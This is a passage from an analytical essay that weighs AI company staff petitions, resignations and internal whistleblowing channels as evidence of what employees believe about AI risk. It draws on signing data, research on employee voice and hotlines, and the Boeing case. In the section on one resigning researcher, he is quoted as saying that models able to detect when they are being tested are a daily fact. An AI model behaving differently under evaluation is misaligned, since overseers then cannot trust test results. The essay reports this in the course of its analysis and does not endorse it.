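Engineers whose invitations mentioned the endorsement would also soon tell their colleagues about it, making the two groups more alike. The researchers could assign whole offices or teams to one version instead, but then they would have far fewer independent units to compare. The experiment would also work poorly on subjects where staff already know what their leaders think. At Anthropic and OpenAI, those subjects include most of what a petition about AI risk would say.

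A smaller version would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could hire online workers for a real job lasting several weeks, survey their views on an issue at the start, and then let them sign a petition that the firm either endorses or doesn't mention. They could also tell a random half of the workers that managers will choose some of them for longer contracts, so that those workers have something to lose. If the endorsement led many more workers who weren't worried about the issue to sign in that half than in the other, dependence on the employer would be the likely cause. However, these workers would know less about the subject than frontier researchers do, and people who know less about a question may be quicker to follow their employer.

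## Staff statements at AI companies compared

No company has run such an experiment. Since 2023, however, staff at AI companies have signed several joint statements, while their managers' positions have ranged from open support to open opposition. Comparing five of these statements is a crude substitute for an experiment, because they also differed in subject, wording and risk to the signer.

| Statement | Organiser | Aimed at | Employer's stance | Signatories | Anonymous | Verification |
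|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | OpenAI employees | OpenAI's board | Executives in favour, board against | At least 725 of about 770 | None reported | Internal list of names |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Current and former staff, mostly of OpenAI | AI companies | No endorsement | 13 | 6 (46%) | Seven public names |
| Letter for SB 1047, September 2024 | Current and former staff | Governor of California | OpenAI, Google and Meta against the bill, Anthropic mildly in favour | More than 100 | Unclear | Unclear |
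| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Outsiders, by their own account | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Unsettled at the time | Nearly 900 | Allowed, share unclear | Organisers said they checked employment |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Staff, with two non-profits in support | US government | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, Google and Meta did not | 1,134 on the first day | 267 (24%) | "Verified", method unclear |

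### The letter for Sam Altman's return

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within four days at least 725 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter attacking the board's competence and threatening mass resignation unless he returned, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, signed too. The letter therefore challenged the board but supported the executives who would run the company if the campaign succeeded.

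The 94 percent signing rate on the letter demanding Altman's return is weak evidence of any one signer's views. Only about 45 people did not sign, so if 100 employees had privately been glad to see him go, at least about 55 of them must have signed. Anyone who did not sign would also have been easy to identify once he was back.

Some evidence suggests that colleagues pressured one another. Business Insider reported that long-serving employees called others late on the Sunday night to urge them to sign, and that some people felt pressured. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a member of the board that had dismissed Altman, signed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that staff had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend to change sides.

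In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had backed Altman's return anyway because he thought the company "would have been destroyed" otherwise, and he called the decision "a Hail Mary", as The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reported. His signature truthfully showed that he wanted Altman back, but a reader who took it as a sign that he trusted Altman would have been badly wrong.

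Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. They had not yet sent the money, and the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the sale was in jeopardy if Altman did not return. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without him. Natasha McCauley, a director at the time, has since testified that she had understood OpenAI's structure as built to resist investor pressure (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Employees waiting to sell their shares had much the same interest as the investors.

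The money cannot explain everything, because staff who followed through and moved to Microsoft would have lost the share sale too. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that current and former employees told Business Insider few people wanted to work at Microsoft, partly for that reason. Most signers probably did want Altman back, whether because they admired him or because they wanted the sale to go through, but their threat to leave was largely a bluff.

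### Statements without an employer's blessing

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was at the other extreme. Its signers told AI companies to stop punishing staff who criticised them over risk, and to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with boards, regulators and outside experts. The statement notes that some signers "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". The Hill reported that thirteen people signed, six of them anonymously. All four of the current OpenAI employees were among the six. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer who gave both a name and a current employer in the industry.

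An unworried employee had no obvious reason to sign such a letter, so each signature was strong evidence of concern. But 13 signatures are almost no evidence of how common the concern was. Other employees may have shared it but thought signing was too risky, may never have seen the letter, or may have disagreed with what it said.

Three of the seven people who gave their names in 2024 are also on the first day's list for *Pacing the Frontier*: Nanda at Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler at Anthropic. They had already warned about AI in public when no employer was encouraging them, so their July signatures are about as independent as a signature can be. Saunders and Ziegler both used to work at OpenAI, so they are also examples of sorting.

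More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed the letter supporting SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill three weeks after the letter. An OpenAI engineer who signed was telling Newsom the opposite of what her employer's lobbyists were telling him. Her signature is therefore better evidence of her own opinion than an OpenAI signature from July 2026, though some signatories were former employees, who risked less by signing.

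In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. In the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Nearly 900 people signed it in a few days, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company shared Anthropic's limits, and within hours he made his own agreement with the Pentagon.

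Five months later the proportions had reversed, with 191 people at Google and 330 at OpenAI signing *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. Altman was speaking publicly about pacing AI by then, so the reversal is weak evidence that support from the top encouraged signing at OpenAI. It is weak because Google employees have campaigned against military work since 2018, and the February letter drew signatures from the whole of Google, most of which has little to do with frontier AI.

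### The July signing rates

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask, who runs the AI non-profit OpenMined, divided each company's signatures by its LinkedIn headcount. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published the results. The shares of anonymous signatures below come from the plain-text copy of the list made the same day.

| Company | Endorsed the statement | Signing rate | Signers in the copy | Anonymous |
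|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 9.8% (546 of 5,567) | 533 | 128 (24%) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 3.3% (350 of 10,473) | 330 | 58 (18%) |
| Google | No | 1.9% (199 of 10,219) | 191 | 67 (35%) |
| Meta | No | Not calculated | 62 | 11 (18%) |

The rates are rough. Trask counted by searching the web page for each company's name, which would also have picked up names in the comments and may be why his totals are slightly higher than the copy's. LinkedIn headcounts depend on what people write in their profiles. The headcount used for Google is about the size of Google DeepMind, but some signers work elsewhere in Google, including a security officer at Google Cloud.

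The copy's totals leave out three senior signers whose employers are listed as "Meta AI", "Google DeepMind" and "OpenAI Foundation". Adding them would raise Meta's count to 63 and barely change the percentages.

It is also unclear how carefully the organisers checked who was signing. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) referred to 1,273 "verified" signatories without describing how they were verified. At least one signatory listed EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, as an employer, so the organisers either defined "frontier AI company" loosely or did not enforce the definition.

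None of these problems is big enough to change the ranking. Anthropic staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI staff and five times that of Google staff. Still, nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed, although their chief executive had, so any pressure from managers to sign was not very strong. An Anthropic employee who didn't sign in July was in a large majority, whereas an OpenAI employee who declined to sign in November 2023 stood out.

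The rates also cover people in very different jobs. Anthropic's signers include a recruiter and several salespeople, who may know no more about unreleased models than a well-informed outsider. Researchers probably signed at a much higher rate than the company as a whole. If, say, Anthropic had 2,000 technical staff and 500 of them signed, their rate would be 25 percent. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people in the industry had signed, and thought the organisers had concentrated on them.

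### Why endorsement alone does not explain the pattern

If only the employer's position mattered, Anthropic and OpenAI would have the highest signing rates and the lowest shares of anonymous signers, and Meta would have the highest anonymous share. The signing rates fit this pattern at the three companies for which they are available, but Meta's anonymous share was as low as OpenAI's, and Anthropic's was higher than either.

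Chance may explain some of these differences. Meta had only 62 signers, so its underlying rate of anonymous signing could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 29 percent, a range that includes Anthropic's figure. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Meta and Google.

A low share of anonymous signatures is also compatible with a lot of fear. An engineer at Meta who was worried about AI risk but feared her managers' reaction could sign anonymously or not sign at all. If most frightened employees didn't sign, the signatories would mostly be less fearful people, who would tend to give their names.

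Many of Meta's signers also had jobs that made signing less risky. About a third of those who gave their names have titles in safety, security or model evaluation. Meta pays them to be concerned about risk, so a manager would hardly be surprised that they signed. Their own leaders had also signed, including Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist, and Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research. These two likely have more day-to-day influence on a Meta researcher's career than Mark Zuckerberg does.

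It is harder to explain why 35 percent of Google's signers hid their names, since two of the company's senior AI leaders signed and Demis Hassabis had spoken in favour of being able to slow down. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and this may have made staff more careful, though that is a guess. Signers may have been hiding their names from someone other than their employer. Even an Anthropic engineer whose chief executive had signed could have wanted to avoid online abuse or awkward questions in future job interviews.

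Sorting may well explain Anthropic's high rate. According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and most early employees came from the AI safety community. Those people would have signed under almost any management. But Anthropic now employs more than 5,000 people, and former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Later hires may have joined for other reasons and picked up their colleagues' views afterwards.

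The differences between companies could have come from what leaders had said in the months and years before the public endorsements, but not from the endorsements, because most people had already signed by then.

Of everything on the list, the comments best fit the employers' positions. About one in five of Meta's signers left a comment on the site, compared with roughly one in ten at Google and one in twenty at OpenAI and Anthropic. People would plausibly explain themselves more where management had not endorsed the statement, either because only the more committed signed there or because they felt they owed colleagues an explanation. One Meta signer added a disclaimer that he did not speak for the company. The numbers are small, with about a dozen comments from Meta, but they are one more reason to give a Meta signature somewhat more weight than an Anthropic one.

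### Soft wording and commercial interest

One criticism of the July statement was that the text was so mild that it concealed what the signers thought. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it was still "softpedaling". He objected especially to the opening hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the commutes it could make possible.

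Mowshowitz shared his regret about that sentence, but thought the organisers had gone about as far as they could without losing important signatories. He expected that people had fought over such phrases behind the scenes. If the wording was softened to keep hesitant researchers on board, the text is roughly what all of them could agree on, but if it was softened to suit the companies, it is closer to what management would tolerate. Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape the language makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

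The other criticism, as summarised in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), is that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents. The timing does not dispel this suspicion. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, the month before the statement, and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November. Many of its employees own shares.

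Supporters reply that staff at four rival companies signed the same text. This is a good answer to the charge that signers were promoting their own company, since a researcher at Meta gains nothing when Anthropic's valuation rises. It is a weaker answer to the charge about regulation, because all four companies are incumbents and could benefit from rules that a newcomer could not afford to follow.

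The signers' comments are better evidence of independence, because several said things that their employers would find expensive or embarrassing. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation "now, before it's too late", arguing that the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that made catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI shared the critics' worry and described his support as conflicted because he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

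Others were less alarmed than the statement might suggest. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google believed that a careless slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. An employee who wanted only to please management would have had little reason to write any of this. But only 70 of the 1,134 signers left comments, and people with strong or unusual opinions are the most likely to comment. The comments show that some signers were thinking for themselves, though those who left none may have been less independent.

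Not all of the non-profits behind the statement were friendly to the companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan in November that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

### What one signer said six weeks later

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training Anthropic's models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name and left no comment on the site. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival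 to be as careful.

Neither company seems likely to endorse a statement containing that sentence. The July text blamed competitive pressure in general, so employees and managers could sign it without criticising their own company's management. Someone could agree with every word whether they thought their employer was behaving well or recklessly.

Two of Coxon's colleagues who had also signed in July then went further than the July text while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He believed the company was trying its best but said it had no plan for making a superintelligent system safe and was "not clearly on track" to get such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI could cause human extinction within a few years.

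These posts suggest that the July wording understated some signers' fears, as Soares had complained. They are only partial evidence of independence, because Anthropic's leaders had warned of catastrophe for years and Altman had just described AI as entering an uncontrollable phase. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is stronger evidence, since Anthropic was weeks away from offering shares to the public. But its prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks", so investors would read something similar from the company itself.

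In a 2022 survey by the research project AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Few of the researchers surveyed worked for an employer that had taken a public position on the matter. People therefore give figures like Hubinger's even without the influence of Anthropic's management.

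Coxon also alleged preference falsification, saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit to more fear in private. If he is right, they are under pressure to understate their fears in public, and critics who accuse them of exaggerating are mistaken. Marks offered some support when he said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. But neither man published private messages or a survey, so their claims rest on what colleagues happened to tell them.

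### The biases of people who leave

Someone who has resigned no longer needs a manager's approval but may still own shares in the company, so a resignation letter is not necessarily more candid than a signed staff statement. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, and told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had nothing more to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Most researchers who had resigned over safety before him presumably kept shares when they left.

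The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right, and several things could have biased him. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, though he criticised both companies. People who have made a drastic decision tend to look for reasons it was necessary. His post also drew more than 115 million views within a day or so, and a careful statement of uncertainty would probably have drawn far fewer.

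Readers can also read more into a resignation than the person alleged. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

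The larger problem is that the people who leave are not typical. If the most worried 1 percent of staff resign each year, outsiders who read only resignation letters will think the whole company is equally worried. Departing staff have also been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself out of control. The story is second-hand, but the engineer was evidently wrong about the timing.

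People who resign "over safety" do not all have the same worry. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he did not say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because of its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. These two resignations and Coxon's therefore do not count as three warnings about the same danger.

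Unlike most cases, Coxon's involves one person who signed in July and resigned in September, so the contrast between his two statements can't be due to differences between people who stay and people who leave. Either he already held the harsher view and the July text didn't allow for it, or he changed his mind in six weeks. He told Axios that recent cyber incidents at AI companies had made the danger evident, and that models that can detect when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact" of the work. The first explanation probably accounts for most of the contrast, since he had spent three years in the field, but the evidence is not conclusive.

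### What staff told a reporter in confidence

By late November, staff at both companies that had endorsed the statement were voicing fears that were not in it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

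Researchers also feared that their own executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several employees said leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks' observation that concern rises with seniority. Both could be true if senior researchers are the most worried and the people who run the business are less so, or if executives are worried but go ahead anyway, which employees might mistake for a lack of concern.

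The companies disputed the implication. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Confidential interviews remove the incentive to please management, which is the main weakness of an endorsed petition, but they have their own weaknesses. The two dozen people interviewed are a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 who work at the two companies, and some were from outside the companies. People who contact reporters or agree to talk to them are more likely than others to be unhappy. Readers cannot check who the sources were or how many held each view. The interviews also describe opinions four months after the petition, following new incidents and new models, so they should not be taken as evidence of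 what staff thought in July.

They still help readers notice what a joint statement is bound to omit. Distrust of executives could not have appeared in a text that executives signed, and a call to stop training would have driven away people such as Vie McCoy, who opposed stopping. These omissions result from how joint statements are made and would have occurred even if every signer had been entirely free.

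### Questions to ask about a staff statement

A reader who comes across the next such statement can learn a good deal from a few questions:

- What had management said about the subject, and did staff know it before they signed? The date of a press release is less important than what people at the company already understood.
- Could anyone tell who had not signed, and would it have mattered to them? This was a serious concern at OpenAI in 2023 and a minor one at Anthropic in 2026.
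- How many people could have signed, and how many of them do work that gives them relevant knowledge?
- Who wrote the text, and did anyone in management see it or ask for changes before staff did?
- What would the signers gain or lose if they got what they asked for, including through their shares?
- Have any of them said the same thing at another employer, or when it was likely to cost them something?
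- Do their own comments, and the accounts of colleagues who left or spoke in confidence, go beyond the shared text or fall short of it?

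## Internal reporting channels when management says it wants to hear

An engineer can agree with all of *Pacing the Frontier* and still have a complaint that no joint statement would include, for instance that her company left bad test results out of a published report. She would normally take it to an internal channel, such as a manager, a hotline, an ombudsperson or a board contact. The evidence suggests that outsiders should check whether a company that endorses its staff's warnings about AI would also welcome her complaint, rather than assume that it would. Most of that evidence comes from restaurants, listed companies and an aircraft manufacturer.

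Researchers who study how people speak up at work distinguish supportive voice, which favours what management is doing, from challenging voice, which aims to change or stop it. At Anthropic or OpenAI, signing the July statement was supportive voice, however frightening the subject, because the company's leaders had taken the same position. Telling those leaders that their latest risk report is wrong is challenging voice, even if everyone involved agrees that AI could be catastrophic.

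### How managers rate people who challenge them

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) reports one field study and two experiments on how managers respond to employees who speak up. The field study covered 281 restaurant managers and the supervisors who evaluated them. According to *Upward Communication*, a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, supervisors gave better ratings to managers who supported existing policies and tended to rate those who challenged the policies as poorer performers. The field study alone is weak evidence that speaking up lowers ratings, since someone who runs a restaurant badly may also have more to complain about.

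In one experiment, Burris had 45 business students and professionals play a manager and read about an employee who either supported or challenged policy. They saw the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas.

In the other experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookstore chain's new music department. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) explains that most members of a team initially favoured an option that looked better than it was. The more often a member challenged that option, the lower the leader rated the member's performance and the less valuable the leader found the comments. Leaders were therefore giving people lower ratings for objections that had merit. However, nobody's career depended on the ratings, and an undergraduate leading a team for one exercise is in a very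 different position from a research director.

Troy Smith and four colleagues later found the same pattern in a study of 315 pairs of leaders and followers in China and an experiment with 528 American adults, which NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes. Leaders gave challengers less authority because they saw them as a threat, and gave supporters more because they took support as a sign of shared goals. But leaders did not feel threatened by challengers who also gave them a lot of practical help, such as taking on extra work at busy times.

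Endorsing a staff risk statement could make internal complaints seem either less or more threatening to a company's leaders. A researcher whose chief executive talks constantly about catastrophe can present her complaint as serving his goals, so she may seem less of a threat. But a leader whose reputation rests on taking risk seriously has more to lose if his own risk report turns out to be careless. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger.

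### Saying the door is open

Whether people speak up at all depends partly on how their managers behave. In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) studied a chain of casual restaurants. They first surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager and about how freely they spoke up, then followed 223 shift managers over ten months.

Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* compares two styles of leadership. An open manager listens to ideas and acts on them, while a transformational one inspires people with a vision and asks them to rise to it. Both styles were associated with more speaking up in the first survey. In the second stage, after controlling for how much people had spoken up before, only openness was still associated with it. For shift managers with poor performance ratings, one graph shows predicted speaking up falling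 as their leader became more transformational.

Essays and interviews by AI chief executives about the fate of humanity are much closer to the transformational style than to openness. Staff can learn from them what the leader cares about, but they learn whether he wants to hear that he is wrong by watching what happened to the last person who told him. Detert and Burris make a similar distinction between an open-door policy and behaviour that makes people feel safe to speak.

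The effects were small. Leaders' behaviour explained an extra 6 percent of the differences in how much people spoke up in the first survey, and 2 percent in the second stage. In the first survey, employees described both their manager and themselves, so a cheerful employee might have scored both highly. Detert and Burris suspect the effect is larger in other industries, because a waiter who dislikes the manager can easily find work at another restaurant. Researchers at AI companies have plenty of job offers, but unvested shares tie many of them to their employer.

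MacMillan and colleagues (2020) found that employees who got on well with their leader sent fewer warnings about threats, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Senior employees and those especially focused on preventing problems were more likely to prioritize such warnings. If AI companies are similar, a junior researcher on a happy team could be among the last to report a problem, perhaps because she does not want to spoil a good relationship with her manager.

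### A test of 250 hotlines

A hotline lets an employee go around her manager. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has in effect required US-listed companies to have one, by obliging them to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether these hotlines work.

Soltes drew a random sample of 250 large American companies and sent nearly all of them four anonymous messages over two months. Each message asked for advice about possible bribery, financial manipulation, harassment or discrimination. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes 2018), an earlier draft, explains that he wrote them as questions partly so that he could see from outside whether anybody dealt with them.

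Soltes found at least one obstacle to reporting at a fifth of the companies, such as a disconnected phone line, a dead link or an email address that bounced. One "anonymous" hotline accepted messages only from company email accounts. At another company, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report. Thirteen percent of companies discouraged anonymity in writing. The estimated likelihood of doing so rose from 10 percent for companies with one recent legal violation to 17 percent for those with three.

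Once a message got through, about 90 percent of companies replied within two weeks, which is evidence against the common suspicion that hotlines are only for show. The answers to the bribery question were less reassuring. In that question, a city council member who might later vote on the company's zoning wanted to use its parking lot for his child's school. Forty-six companies answered without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. If compliance offices disagree this much about the use of a parking lot, they are likely to struggle to judge whether a dangerous-capability test was long enough.

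Soltes points out that a company can have a working hotline but fail to investigate the reports it receives. He quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. The manager wrote that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. Staff had called more than seven times over two years about one theft scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000 but might have cost $7,000 if someone had followed up on the first call.

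His test was also fairly easy for the companies. They were large, so most had compliance departments, and none of his messages accused a chief executive of anything.

### What the number of reports shows

If an AI company announces that its safety hotline received only three reports all year, it may be that few people saw a problem, or that many did but few were willing to report it.

Suppose two hypothetical companies each receive 12 internal reports. At the first, 20 researchers notice something seriously wrong and 60 percent report it, so 8 stay silent. At the second, 120 notice and 10 percent report it, so 108 stay silent. If the second company then earned enough trust for 40 percent to report, it would receive 48 reports without any new problems having occurred.

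When an internal channel receives no reports, staff may have seen no serious problems, or they may have seen some and not reported them. If five people have seen a serious problem and each independently has a 60 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that management hears nothing is 1 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it is 59 percent. Directors can therefore be reassured by a lack of reports only if they have other reasons to think that people trust the channel.

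Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies, obtained through NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other businesses. Companies with more reports later faced fewer fines and lawsuits, and for smaller amounts. The opposite would be expected if more reports mainly meant more wrongdoing.

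The two professors gave figures from an earlier draft in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A company that used its internal reporting system one standard deviation more than another had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. They found no sign that active use of internal systems led to more reports to regulators.

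Their explanation is that reports let managers fix problems early. This is plausible, but well-run companies may simply be more likely both to promote their hotlines and to stay out of court. In the draft, companies with weaker governance used their systems less, which fits this alternative too. The results do undermine the belief that a busy hotline is a bad sign.

About 55 percent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8 percent concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7 percent concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress required these systems. An AI company could have a busy and trusted hotline that nobody uses to report a dangerous model, so outsiders would learn almost nothing about safety from a total that combines all subjects.

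### Boeing's Speak Up

Boeing is the best-documented case of a company that urged employees to raise safety concerns but had trouble getting them to do so. In 2019, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, Boeing opened an online portal called Speak Up, where employees could report concerns confidentially. The next year, senior management led a campaign called "Seek, Speak & Listen". Congress required an outside review, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appointed an expert panel that worked from March 2023 to February 2024.

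The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, describes employees who did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and did not understand when to use each reporting system. Most preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically, so a count of Speak Up reports would have missed many of the concerns employees raised.

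Some Boeing employees had good reason to hesitate before reporting safety concerns. Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also be assigned to investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the company. Employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome. The panel wrote that Boeing had paid attention to "Speak" and little or none to "Seek" or "Listen".

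More than 1,000 Boeing employees also inspect and approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The law requires them to act independently of the company that pays them. The panel thought Boeing had reduced interference by moving them under separate management and giving them an ombudsperson. But Boeing could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings, and some of these employees said they were reassigned without requesting it after they raised concerns. A researcher who tests their own AI company's models for dangerous abilities is in much the same position but lacks the legal status.

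The report is limited as evidence because it gives no figures for how many employees distrusted Speak Up, and some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. A preference for telling one's manager can also reflect trust in the manager. Still, the panel included NASA specialists and found the same doubts in interviews across six sites, and the FAA did not dispute its conclusions. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations, including one for investigations independent enough that employees would not fear retaliation.

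Boeing's leaders may have been sincere in their campaign, but employees judged it by who would read their reports and what that person could do to them.

### What AI companies offer

OpenAI's first big dispute over speaking up concerned former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. This put at risk nearly $2 million in vested shares, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the agreement.

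Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. One of its co-founders acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance agreements had contained them and said the company would not enforce them. That October, Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangers from more capable models. It promised not to impose non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

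These changes removed a heavy penalty for critics who leave. Confidentiality agreements remain, and current employees still depend on managers for pay and projects.

The companies' internal channels differ mainly in how specific they are to AI:

- **OpenAI** published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024. It also has an anonymous hotline for employees, and a safety committee of its board.
- **Anthropic**'s scaling policy of October 2024 lets staff anonymously tell its Responsible Scaling Officer that the company may be breaking the policy. The officer must pass serious cases to the board.
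- **Google DeepMind** comes under the code of conduct of its parent, Alphabet, which directs employees to managers, personnel staff or a compliance helpline and forbids retaliation.
- **Meta** likewise has a general code of conduct that covers every kind of misconduct.

Alphabet and Meta are listed companies, so they must also accept anonymous complaints about accounting. Anthropic took on the same duty when it listed in November 2026. The duty does not cover complaints about models.

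A published policy shows where a report goes first, and the Boeing case suggests also checking who handles it afterwards. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it appointed co-founder Jared Kaplan, who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as Responsible Scaling Officer. He understands the subject far better than an outside compliance firm would, but he also helped build the models and run the company. A researcher who disputes the company's risk assessment would therefore be complaining to one of the people with the most at stake in it.

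None of the four companies has published enough about the use of its channels for outsiders to judge whether staff trust them. Individual cases rarely settle the question. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the allegation. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger protection, argue that staff draw a lesson from such a case because almost nobody can prove retaliation. That seems right, and it would hold even if OpenAI's account were accurate.

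### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. This works for fraud, but building a dangerous AI model is mostly legal. The important difference between the newer laws is therefore whether they protect an employee who reports a danger, and how serious the danger must be.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first state law written for employees of frontier AI companies. It protects those who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a "catastrophic" risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also protects those who report that a company has broken SB 53 itself, a protection Sayidali and colleagues leave out when they criticise the high threshold. Large developers must give employees an anonymous internal channel and update each reporter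 monthly, which many Boeing employees lacked. They must also pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

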